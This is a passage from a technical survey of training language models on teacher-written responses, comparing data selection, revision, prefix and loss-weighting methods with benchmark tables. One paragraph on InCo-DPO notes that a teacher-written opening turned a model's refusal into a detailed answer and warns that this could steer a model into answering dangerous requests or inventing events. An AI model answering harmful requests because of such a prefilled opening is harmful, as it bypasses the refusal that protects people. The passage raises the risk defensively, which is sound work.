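4. Keep the most likely response.

This needs one forward pass per candidate and no gradients, but a developer has to repeat it for every new target model. The score should be the mean token log-likelihood, not the total.

In the main experiment, six models wrote extra solutions to about 80,000 problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the solutions each found most likely, and compared the results with three other training sets. The figures are average percentages over nine coding and mathematics scores:

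| Training responses | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| All from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest teacher | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Random, three times as many | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| Most likely under the target model | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

The 11.6-point gain over the original dataset for Qwen2.5-7B may be overstated. Two of the nine scores used to calculate the 45.1 are identical to those of the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like a copying error. Without that benchmark, the gain is 7.4 points.

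None of these comparisons uses a random selection of the same size from the same pool, which would be the fairest test. A second experiment does. It used 350,400 prompts from the open Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 training data, each with at least two different responses. Selecting the most likely response gave average scores 2.5 to 3.8 points higher than selecting at random, depending on the model. Selecting the least likely response gave scores 2.0 to 3.5 points lower than random. (The results table labels this last condition "Highest", evidently by mistake.)

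The candidates can all come from one teacher, so the method is useful to a developer who has access to only one strong teacher. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and kept the one closest to Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.1%, compared with 25.8% for an existing dataset of Qwen2.5-72B responses.

Closeness alone doesn't make responses good training data, though. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model. Average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original dataset, which they attribute to a loss of diversity. In supervised fine-tuning, a model's own solutions also contain little that it doesn't already know, whereas a preference pair adds a judgement about which of two responses is better.

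A likelihood filter could also discard the teacher responses that would teach the target model something new. If one correct solution contains an unfamiliar step and another is a routine calculation, the model will probably assign a higher likelihood to the routine one. Keeping only that solution does no harm if both teach the same thing, but the model may need the unfamiliar step for harder problems.

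### Using the teacher's stored likelihoods

A developer who trained the teacher with reinforcement learning may be able to skip the scoring, because that training computes the teacher's log-likelihood for every sampled response and the developer can save those values. Tiwari and colleagues use them as a proxy for the target model's log-likelihoods. The proxy works if the two models rank the responses to a prompt in a similar order, even if their absolute likelihoods differ.

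To test this, they scored all the saved responses with each target model. For each prompt, they checked whether the response with the highest probability under the target model was among the teacher's top one, two or three. Agreement was highest for the Qwen3 models, which are from the teachers' own family, and lowest for Gemma-2-2B. The agreement held for both correct and incorrect responses, so the proxy can be used to choose both members of a pair. A rejected response that is likely under the target model is a sensible choice, because lowering the probability of a very unlikely one causes more of the squeezing effect.

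Choosing responses by the teacher's likelihood raised MATH500 accuracy over random choice on the same prompts, by an average of 1.5 points for supervised fine-tuning and 1.7 points for DPO. With DPO it helped in eight of ten cases, and both exceptions were Gemma-2-2B, whose score fell from 7.2% to 4.3% with one teacher and from 5.0% to 4.4% with the other. The proxy therefore failed on the target model that agreed least with the teacher and most needed closer data.

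For fine-tuning, using the target model's own likelihoods, as in GRAPE, added another 1.1 to 1.2 points on MATH500 over the proxy but made no clear difference in coding. These gains are modest, given that a large archive has to be scored again with each target model. The proxy avoids this extra scoring, but it requires the teacher's training logs. Developers who can access the teacher only as a service don't have those logs, so they have to score the text with the target model anyway.

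Both kinds of score can favour repetition. In one coding task, Tiwari and colleagues found that the correct teacher response with the highest likelihood was a working program followed by a single word repeated up to the limit of 8,192 tokens. The response chosen at random had 37 tokens. Over 3,252 coding tasks, selecting by likelihood reduced the median length from 100 tokens to 79, but it picked 34 responses that hit the limit, compared with 14 for random choice. They suggest a simple length or repetition filter.

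Random choice can also select cluttered responses. For another task, it selected a correct function followed by thousands of tokens of unrelated Android code. The extra code did not affect the automatic test, which ran only the function. The most likely response from the same batch was a clean 114-token solution.

### Correcting the model's own response

A developer can ask the teacher to correct the target model's answer with as few changes as possible, instead of asking for a new one. The correction becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used this method, which they called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), to build their dataset of small GPT-4-turbo revisions.

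A lightly revised response can still be very unlikely under the model if the correct words are ones it would hardly ever produce. The model's own 100-token response, at an average log-probability of −0.4 per token, totals −40. If the teacher replaces five tokens with ones at −8.4 each and the other tokens keep their probabilities, the total falls to −80. With ten replacements it falls to −120, as low as the response the teacher wrote from scratch.

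Revision also changes what the model learns from the pair under DPO. The two responses are identical up to the first edit, so the tokens before it cancel exactly in the margin. After that edit, the contexts differ but much of the text is still the same. The loss therefore depends mostly on the edits and much less on differences in tone or layout between the teacher and the model.

The drawback is that similar responses are prone to likelihood displacement. Yang, Luo and colleagues saw this in their work on OPA-DPO, a method for reducing false statements in image descriptions. It hurt the results, so they added a term to the loss to counteract it.

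In OPA-DPO, the teacher GPT-4V sees the image, the prompt, the target model's response and a reference answer. It rates how badly each sentence of the response misdescribes the image and makes minimal changes to the wrong ones. This method needs a teacher call for every response, and another model can't reuse the corrections because they start from the target model's mistakes. Minimal changes also work poorly when the whole approach is wrong. For example, if a proof begins with a false lemma, the teacher might as well write a new proof from scratch.

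### Letting the teacher write the opening

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines teacher text and the model's own text within a single response. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes only the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens. The target model then continues at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.8, which favours continuations to which the model assigns higher probability. A reward model scores five such responses per prompt, and the best becomes the chosen response and the worst the rejected one.

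Both responses in the pair have an opening by the teacher and a continuation by the target model, so authorship doesn't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. The teacher's opening also barely lowers the average log-probability per token. Even if four opening tokens had a log-probability of −8.4 each instead of −0.4, the mean over a 300-token response would fall by about 0.1.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared this with pairs written entirely by the teacher and pairs written entirely by the target model. They also had the target model rewrite complete teacher responses in its own words. The last column measures how typical the responses are of Gemma-2-9B-it, by comparing each token's probability with the average for tokens sampled at the same position. A value near 1 is typical. The other figures are win rates in percent:

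| Source of both responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B-it, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B-it, Arena-Hard | Consistency with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 0.54 |
| Target model | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 | 0.91 |
| Teacher's opening, target's continuation | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 0.90 |
| Target's rewrite of the teacher's response | | | 68.4 | 56.9 | 0.68 |

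Wang, Li and colleagues started from the observation that the reward for the first 100 tokens of a response correlates at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response. This figure is somewhat inflated, because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made the two rewards identical. One of their examples suggests a more specific reason why a few tokens would make a difference. Asked to describe a particular event, the model refused, but when given the opening "A few years ago", it described one in detail. The opening steered the model towards a kind of answer that it could already give but usually didn't.

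If a teacher's opening can turn a refusal into an answer, as in this example, it could also lead the model to answer a dangerous request or make up an event. The prompts and benchmarks in this work don't test safety, so a developer should leave safety prompts out of the method or check the responses separately.

The gains over the model's own responses seem real but may be slightly overstated. The team searched for the best learning rate for InCo-DPO, whereas the runs on the model's own responses used settings recommended in earlier work. The lower temperature doesn't fully explain the gains, because InCo-DPO still reached 70.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with Gemma at the usual 0.8. The method also helped with two other prompt sets and two other teachers. The most striking result came from the teacher Athene-70B, whose complete responses gave 57.2% while its openings gave 70.1%.

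As the teacher's opening got longer, the reward rose quickly up to about ten tokens, then slowly, and fell beyond 50, while consistency kept falling. The method therefore needs very little text from the teacher, but it can't supply a long chain of reasoning that the target model is unable to continue.

Rewriting keeps more of the teacher's content, and the rewritten responses had slightly higher rewards. With plain DPO, however, training on them did no better than training on the model's own responses. The quality of the rewrites also depends on the prompt's wording, and a prompt that suited Gemma could make Llama-3's rewrites score worse than its unaided responses.

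### Giving the same model extra information

*TeachBack* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher. As the student, the model sees only the problem. As the teacher, it also sees the last part of a reference solution, presented as optional working notes, and is told to solve the problem from the beginning.

One might expect the mismatch to disappear, since both responses come from the same parameters, but it doesn't. Ji and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 256 mathematics problems with various amounts of help and counted phrases that signal exploration, doubt, checking, backtracking or a new plan:

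| What the model sees besides the problem | Correct | Mean length in tokens | Exploratory phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.9% | 7,459 | 17.2 |
| Last quarter of the solution, as notes | 87.3% | 4,210 | 11.6 |
| Last half, as notes | 88.3% | 3,606 | 9.9 |
| Whole solution, as notes | 87.7% | 2,719 | 7.9 |
| Whole solution, with instructions to write a self-contained answer | 99.1% | 1,314 | 6.6 |

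(Part of the gain in accuracy comes from finishing in time, because 7.4% of the unaided responses hit the length limit.)

The more the model knows in advance, the less its response resembles that of a model that has to find the answer. Even if every step is correct, the response can be a poor example because it doesn't show how to search for the answer or recover from a mistake. An outside teacher that sees a reference answer while writing training data can have the same problem. Ji and colleagues settled on notes covering a quarter to a half of the solution.

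They then trained on preferences in both directions. The model learns to prefer the teacher's response when given only the problem, and the student's response when also given the notes. The second preference is supposed to keep the teacher from taking shortcuts. This changes the training objective as well as the data. The average score on three competition benchmarks rose from 53.2% to 57.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 75.4% to 77.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 77.4% to 79.9% for Qwen3-8B.

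Learning from better teacher answers does not explain these gains. Ji and colleagues varied the weights of the two preference directions in separate 300-step runs with Qwen3-1.7B. The final average was 45.4% with only the preference for the teacher's response, and 54.0% with only the reversed preference, in which the teacher's response is always rejected. A mixture weighted three to one towards the reversed preference also reached 54.0%. Training only on the preference for the teacher's response also made both the student's and the teacher's responses shorter. That fits the pattern seen with other fixed roles, since the teacher's responses start out much shorter than the student's and length is an easy way to tell them apart.

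### Fine-tuning on teacher responses first

A warm start fine-tunes the model before preference training instead of changing the data. Rafailov and colleagues used one as a stopgap for public datasets, and took the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

The choice of reference model affects how much DPO learns from each pair. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the teacher's response from −120 to −80 and leaves that of the model's own response at −40, so the gap shrinks to 40. If the fine-tuned model becomes the reference, the margin starts at zero and the weight at 0.5. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the margin starts at $0.1\times40=4$ and the weight at 0.018, so DPO would learn very little from the pair.

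When the fine-tuned model becomes the reference, the KL penalty also no longer counts how far fine-tuning moved the model from the original, which can be most of the total change. In OPA-DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence per token from the original model was 0.276 after fine-tuning, seven times as much as after DPO alone. Because the penalty doesn't limit the change made by a warm start, someone has to check that the fine-tuned model is still good.

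The full OPA-DPO procedure has four steps:

1. Sample responses to images and prompts from the target model.
2. Have GPT-4V correct them with minimal changes.
3. Fine-tune on the corrected responses and the reference answers. Yang, Luo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters, for two epochs.
4. Run DPO from the fine-tuned model for four epochs, with the original responses as rejected.

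They used 4,800 examples and a loss with extra terms for images and for anchoring the chosen response. An ablation left out only the fine-tuning. These are percentages on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images. The hallucination rate is the share of descriptions with something false in them, and coverage is the share of the annotated objects that the descriptions mention:

| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 7B | Coverage, 13B |
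|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 48.0 | 50.4 |
| Both | 11.6 | 12.8 | 47.9 | 48.3 |

Using both steps clearly works best, but the smaller model's results don't show that fine-tuning made DPO more effective. DPO lowered that model's hallucination rate by about 12 points whether or not it was fine-tuned first. The larger model gives better evidence, since DPO lowered its rate by 8.6 points after fine-tuning and by 4.3 without it. The DPO step also accounts for the fall in coverage, so the models made fewer false claims partly by saying less.

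DPO alone cut the 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate by a third, even though it hardly made the corrected responses more likely. The model probably learned to avoid its own errors without learning GPT-4V's corrections. The warm start matters less if the developer only needs the model to avoid errors.

OPA-DPO isn't clearly better than using the model's own responses, either. RLAIF-V, which uses an open model to rank pairs of the model's own responses, needed 16,000 examples and reached a hallucination rate of 16.2% on AMBER with the smaller model. RLAIF-V did better than OPA-DPO on MMHal-Bench, at 38% against 45%, but that benchmark has only 96 questions, so the difference could be chance.

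### A warm start from saved responses

Tiwari and colleagues combine a warm start with likelihood selection, and generate no new text. Their recipe uses only the teacher's saved responses:

1. Take the prompts that the teacher solved in every attempt. Fine-tune the target model on the most likely correct response to each.
2. Take the prompts that the teacher solved only sometimes, and pair the most likely correct response with the most likely incorrect one.
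3. Sort these pairs from easy to hard by the teacher's success rate, and run DPO on them from the fine-tuned model.

The warm start can be very small. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the model made six passes over only 519 examples before DPO on 10,378 pairs. The order of the prompts made little difference.

The table gives MATH500 scores in percent with the 8-billion-parameter teacher. The last column is the usual alternative, in which the finished teacher writes new solutions for fine-tuning:

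| Target model | Warm start only | DPO only | Both | Fine-tuning on new solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 62.3 | 60.1 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 52.6 | 46.9 | 54.1 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.4 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.7 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 20.6 |

The recipe was at a disadvantage here, because the new solutions were for problems closer to the benchmark. It came within 0.4 points of fine-tuning on new solutions when averaged over both teachers and five mathematics benchmarks, and in coding it was 0.9 points ahead. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. With the smaller teacher, the recipe avoided generating 58 million tokens of mathematics. Checkpoints were chosen using MATH500 itself, so all the scores in the table are probably slightly too high.

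With the smaller teacher, Gemma-2-2B scored 17.1% using the recipe, far above DPO alone but below the 21.8% from simple fine-tuning on the responses to which Gemma assigned the highest probability. The DPO stage did not improve Gemma's average over the mathematics benchmarks, which was 13.8% after the warm start and 13.6% after DPO.

### What a warm start can damage or miss

The warm start also uses off-policy text, so it has some of the same problem. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier findings that imitating text far from a model's own distribution can weaken generalisation and make the model forget. The GRAPE experiments provide a little direct evidence. On MMLU, Mistral-7B scored 59.2% after fine-tuning on the most likely responses and 56.1% after fine-tuning on the least likely ones. The difference was 1.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and practically zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

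Fine-tuning can also do more serious harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 17.4% of the HumanEval+ coding problems before training, but only 8.5% after fine-tuning on correct programs chosen at random from the teacher's saved responses. Choosing the programs that Qwen found most likely recovered little of the loss, raising the score to 10.1%. The same model solved 22.8% after fine-tuning on new programs from the finished teacher, so the saved responses were probably at fault, perhaps because some had unrelated text after the program.

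Some mismatch also usually remains after fine-tuning. The model quickly learns wording and layout that recur in thousands of responses, but a fact or an idea that appears in only one is much harder to learn. In the version of the teacher's response with ten very unlikely tokens, the other 90 could become more likely while the likelihoods of those ten hardly changed. The problem is greater if the warm start uses easy prompts and DPO uses hard ones, as in the rollout recipe. The developer should therefore measure likelihoods on the DPO pairs again after fine-tuning, and look at the least likely tokens as well as the mean.

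The rejected responses also become outdated once the model has changed, as in any offline run. Sampling new ones from the fine-tuned model avoids this but requires another round of generation and scoring.

A warm start helps little when the target model already assigns high probability to the teacher's responses. For Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding one before DPO changed MATH500 scores by at most three points and sometimes lowered them. Before using a warm start, a developer should compare short runs of fine-tuning alone, DPO alone and both together. If fine-tuning alone does as well as both, as it did for Gemma-2-2B, the developer can skip the DPO stage.

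## Changing the loss: weights, schedules and anchors

Choosing, editing or rewriting teacher responses takes extra work, and some useful responses remain unlikely under the model whatever a developer does. A developer can instead keep the data and change the loss to adjust how strongly each response affects training. Some losses give unlikely responses less weight. Others stop the chosen response from losing probability, or keep its gradient large for longer.

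### Weighting pairs by likelihood

DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first update. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) gives more weight to pairs that the target model is likely to produce. Zhou and colleagues derive the weight from an imagined experiment. Treat the dataset as a lookup table that can label only the pairs it contains. Draw a prompt, sample two responses from the current model, and keep them only if the table has a label for that pair. After endless repetition, each pair turns up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Running DPO on the resampled pairs is then equivalent to minimising

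$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

on the original data. The gradient treats the weights as constants. Otherwise the model could lower the loss just by making the pairs themselves less likely.

These exact weights are useless in practice. In the running example, a pair of the model's own 100-token responses, each with a log-probability of −40, gets a weight of $e^{-80}$. The hybrid pair, at −120 and −40, gets $e^{-160}$. The first pair would count $e^{80}$ times as much, so the hybrid pair would contribute almost nothing to training. Long responses have the same problem even when the model wrote them, because its own 300-token response also has a log-probability of −120.

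Zhou and colleagues therefore use the average per token, $w(x,y)=e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y\mid x)}$, which gives 0.67 for the model's own response and 0.30 for the teacher's. A pair of the model's own responses now has a weight of $0.67\times0.67=0.45$, and the hybrid pair has a weight of $0.30\times0.67=0.20$, a bit less than half as much.

One problem remains. A model is less certain on some prompts than on others, so even its own samples can get low weights. The default version of WPO, *sampled alignment*, divides each token's probability by $c_t$, the probability that a token sampled at position $t$ would have on average. In logarithms, the weight becomes

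$$\log w(x,y)=\bar\ell_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log c_t,\qquad c_t=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2$$

If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, each token's probability and the average are both 0.1, so the ratio is 1. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.38, and the model's own samples get a weight of about 0.94. A simpler version, *greedy alignment*, divides by the probability of the most likely token instead. It would give those samples a weight of only 0.71, and it produced slightly worse models.

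The weights change during training. If the rejected response's log-probability falls from −40 to −60, its weight drops from 0.67 to 0.55 (without alignment), so a response has less influence on WPO training as it becomes less likely. This should reduce the squeezing effect.

### Why WPO isn't an importance correction

WPO resembles *importance weighting*, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the correct weight for a preference pair. If $\mu$ is the distribution that generated the responses, it is

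$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

WPO's original formula has only the numerator of the ratio. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the data came from a model that gives every response the same probability. For the model's own long response, the true ratio is 1 at the start of training because the same model generated it, but the numerator alone is $e^{-120}$.

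With the teacher's probabilities, one could compute the true ratio for a hybrid pair too, but it wouldn't help much. If the teacher assigns its own response a log-probability of −40 and the target model assigns it −120, the ratio is $e^{-80}$, so an unbiased correction would effectively discard the pair.

Exact ratios also become erratic on data from the reference model. They all start at 1, but a response whose log-probability has risen by 20 gets a ratio of about 500 million, and a few such responses can dominate the batch. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024), which trains on stored responses from the reference model, caps the ratio at $e$, about 2.7. The cap prevents very large weights, but responses that have become unlikely can still get weights close to zero.

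Ackermann and colleagues mention another fix, raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. In the running example, the power 1/100 turns $e^{-80}$ into 0.45, the same factor by which WPO's unaligned weights reduce the hybrid pair's influence relative to an own pair. This flattening makes the weights usable, but the weighted loss no longer estimates the loss on the model's own responses. WPO is best seen as a sensible heuristic that gives more weight to familiar text.

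Even a correct weight has a limited effect, because multiplying a pair's loss by a positive number doesn't change where that loss is lowest. It changes how fast the model learns from the pair and which pairs it fits best when it can't fit them all. If every pair in a dataset gets a weight near 0.20, an optimiser like Adam, which rescales its updates, cancels the factor almost completely. WPO should therefore help most with datasets that mix near and distant pairs, and least with a uniform set of hybrid pairs from one teacher.

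Whichever formula is used, down-weighting also reduces the influence of unfamiliar style and missing knowledge alike. In WPO, the teacher's response gets a weight of 0.30 whether all 100 of its tokens are slightly unusual or 90 are ordinary and ten contain facts that the model lacks. When the teacher is there to supply what the target model can't produce, the most valuable pairs may therefore get the lowest weights.

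### How well WPO works

Zhou and colleagues trained two models with each loss five times, at $\beta=0.01$. The off-policy data were the UltraFeedback pairs, and the pooled data drew both responses from a mixture of the model's own samples and GPT-4-turbo's. These are the average length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Data | Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.5 | 26.0 |
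| Off-policy | DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| Off-policy | WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Pooled | DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Pooled | WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |
| Pooled plus UltraFeedback | WPO | 43.1 | 48.6 |

For Llama, WPO's advantage was 5.6 points on off-policy data, about nine times the standard error across runs. On the pooled data it was 1.6 points, or about two standard errors. A smaller gain is expected when the data is closer to the model's own outputs, although Mistral gained about 4 points in both cases. Changing the data mattered more than changing the loss, since Llama gained 16 points from switching to pooled data under plain DPO.

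Llama trained on off-policy data scored almost the same on MT-Bench with DPO (8.10) and WPO (8.14). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations that a language model marks out of 10. Adding UltraFeedback to the pooled data helped, but the table has no DPO run on that combination, so the improvement may not come from WPO's weights.

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran a harder test on speech in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*. They trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter model that generates speech as a sequence of tokens, on hybrid pairs with fixed roles. The chosen response was always an outside recording and the rejected one was always CosyVoice's own output. Before this training, the model's word error rate, as measured by speech recognition, was 3.87%. DPO raised it to 4.59% and WPO to 4.81%. WPO may have failed to prevent the increase because nearly all the pairs were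 distant in the same way.

### Phasing the teacher in

WRPO, the method that Yang, Wan and colleagues developed for learning from ten teachers, adds a closer chosen response instead of weighting the whole pair. Each training example has four parts: a prompt, the best teacher response $y_s$, the target model's best response $y_t$ and its worst response $y_l$. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

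$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{WRPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\hat r(x,y_s)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat r(x,y_t)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is DPO on the model's own responses, and at $\alpha=1$ it is DPO on hybrid pairs. Yang, Wan and colleagues describe a gradual shift of reliance from the target model to the teachers, but in the main experiment $\alpha$ rose linearly from 0 to only 0.1. The model's own chosen response therefore had nine times the teacher's weight at the end and 19 times on average.

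The small coefficient makes it harder to reduce the loss by learning the teacher's style. At $\beta=0.01$, a rise of 20 in the log-probability of the teacher's response adds 0.2 to the margin in plain DPO, but at most 0.02 in WRPO. To widen the margin much further, the model has to learn the difference between its own good and bad responses. The loss still steadily pushes up the probability of the teacher's response, much like a small amount of supervised fine-tuning.

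The main comparison started from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after a warm start on a third of the data:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 27.2 | 24.7 | 7.36 |
| Then DPO on its own responses | 50.7 | 40.2 | 7.61 |
| Then WRPO | 55.9 | 46.2 | 7.63 |
| Mistral-Large, one of the teachers | 54.3 | 70.4 | 8.57 |

WRPO gained 5.2 points over DPO on AlpacaEval and 6.0 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions. The 8-billion-parameter model beat all ten of its teachers on AlpacaEval but remained far behind the best of them on Arena-Hard. The model had learned to write answers that the AlpacaEval judge rates highly without acquiring most of Mistral-Large's ability.

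The idea also works with other preference losses, but the gains are smaller. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 53.9% to 55.8% with SimPO, which uses mean log-likelihoods and no reference model, and from 51.1% to 53.3% with IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss.

WRPO requires sampling and scoring several responses from the target model for every prompt, so it takes no less work than collecting on-policy data. It also assumes that the model can produce a decent response itself. On a problem that the model always gets wrong, $y_t$ is only the highest-scoring wrong response, yet at $\alpha=0.1$ it gets 90% of the weight that the loss puts on preferred responses.

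### Holding up the chosen response

Neither WPO nor WRPO guarantees that the chosen response becomes more likely, because both losses still depend on a difference. An *anchor* is an added term that depends on the chosen response alone. The simplest is a supervised fine-tuning term:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The anchor pushes the teacher's response up with strength $\lambda$, which stays constant as the margin grows. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's own push starts at $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ and falls to 0.012 once the margin reaches 2. With $\lambda=0.01$, the anchor adds little at first but supplies nearly half of the total push at a margin of 2. It therefore works against both saturation and likelihood displacement. The drawback is that it keeps training the model to copy everything about the teacher's response, including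 its style and errors.

An anchor can also be one-sided, with a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. In the earlier displacement example, the teacher's response lost 10 in log-probability and the model's own lost 20, so the DPO margin was 1. Subtracting a penalty of twice the teacher's response's fall changes the margin to $0.1\times(20-10-20)=-1$, and the loss rises above its starting value. This blocks displacement without forcing imitation, but it does nothing about saturation, because the penalty is zero whenever the chosen response is rising. It also blocks benign displacement, where probability moves to a response better than either in the pair.

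Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, who cite DPO-Positive (2024) among earlier reports of falling chosen probabilities, change the rejected side instead. They multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

One step with this loss changes the chosen response's log-probability by the same amount as a DPO step, plus a term proportional to $(1-f)$ times the inner product of the two responses' log-likelihood gradients. The inner product is positive when lowering one response's log-probability also lowers the other's, which was the case for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs under a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The method also produces a smaller margin between the two responses than DPO does.

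After training on UltraFeedback, held-out chosen responses were much more likely with $f=0.95$ than with DPO, with a perplexity of 4.5 compared with 19.0. The effect on quality was much less clear. On MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with $f=0.9$, 6.44 with $f=0.95$ and 6.12 with $f=0.5$. The scores rise and fall between neighbouring settings, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also report higher win rates than DPO, but their judge was given the dataset's reference answer and rewarded closeness to it, which favours a method designed to keep that answer likely.

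DPO-Shift doesn't rule out displacement either. The loss still decreases if the chosen response's log-probability falls by less than $f$ times as much as the rejected one's. In the example with falls of 10 and 20, the margin is 0.9 at $f=0.95$, only slightly below DPO's 1. The method is also less relevant to hybrid pairs, whose responses differ more, so lowering the probability of one should lower the other's less.

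Vu and colleagues compared DPO and WPO with two losses that have separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses. One was APO-zero, a variant of the anchored preference optimisation that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed, and the other was noise contrastive alignment (NCA). CosyVoice learned either from human recordings or from the output of a stronger speech model, Qwen3-TTS. The table gives word error rates in percent, and the change in the log-likelihood per token of the expert speech:

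| Loss | Errors, recordings | Change in likelihood | Errors, Qwen3-TTS | Change in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.87 | | 3.87 | |
| DPO | 4.59 | −0.35 | 3.27 | −0.32 |
| WPO | 4.81 | −0.30 | 3.22 | −0.27 |
| APO-zero | 3.73 | +0.08 | 3.32 | +0.15 |
| NCA | 3.76 | +0.03 | 3.62 | +0.04 |

In training on recordings, only the two anchored losses avoided making the model worse. All four losses improved it when the training data was synthetic speech from Qwen3-TTS, and DPO and WPO did best even though the expert speech became less likely under the model. The two datasets gave different results partly because CosyVoice must convert speech into its own tokens before learning from it, and the conversion removed most of the recordings' advantage in clarity but little of Qwen3-TTS's. The anchors protected the model when the chosen responses were barely better than its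 own, but NCA's anchor reduced the gain when they were clearly better.

The anchored losses were also far less sensitive to $\beta$. When Vu and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01 with the recordings, the error rate rose to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO but stayed below 3.8% with the two anchored losses. A $\beta$ of 0.01 had worked well for WPO on text, so a developer can't assume that a setting carries over to another kind of model. All of these speech results come from single runs, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

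### Ignoring a reference model that disagrees

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, go after saturation directly. They call a pair *pessimistic* if the reference model considers the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. On such a pair the DPO weight can fade while the trained model still ranks the responses wrongly, which they call premature satisfaction. With $\delta$ for the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one, their loss, HyPO, replaces DPO's margin with

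$$m=\beta\big(\delta_\theta-\max(0,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

HyPO changes nothing on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. On the hybrid pair, it replaces the $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of −80 with zero, so the margin starts at −8 instead of 0. The weight then stays near 1 until the teacher's response is almost as likely as the model's own.

The table compares the upward push on the teacher's response under several losses, as a multiple of $\beta$. It assumes $\beta=0.1$ and that the model's own responses stay at −40:

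| Loss | Teacher's response at −120 | At −100 | At −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| WPO, without alignment | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| WRPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| DPO with an anchor, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| HyPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

WPO gives this pair a low weight because the model is unlikely to write the teacher's response, while HyPO gives it a high weight for the same reason. Which is better depends on why the response is unlikely. If it contains a correct step that the model lacks, the extra weight is what a developer wants. If the label is wrong, or the main difference is the teacher's style, HyPO reinforces the error more strongly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the risk from wrong labels, which is a particular concern for datasets that assume the teacher's response is always better.

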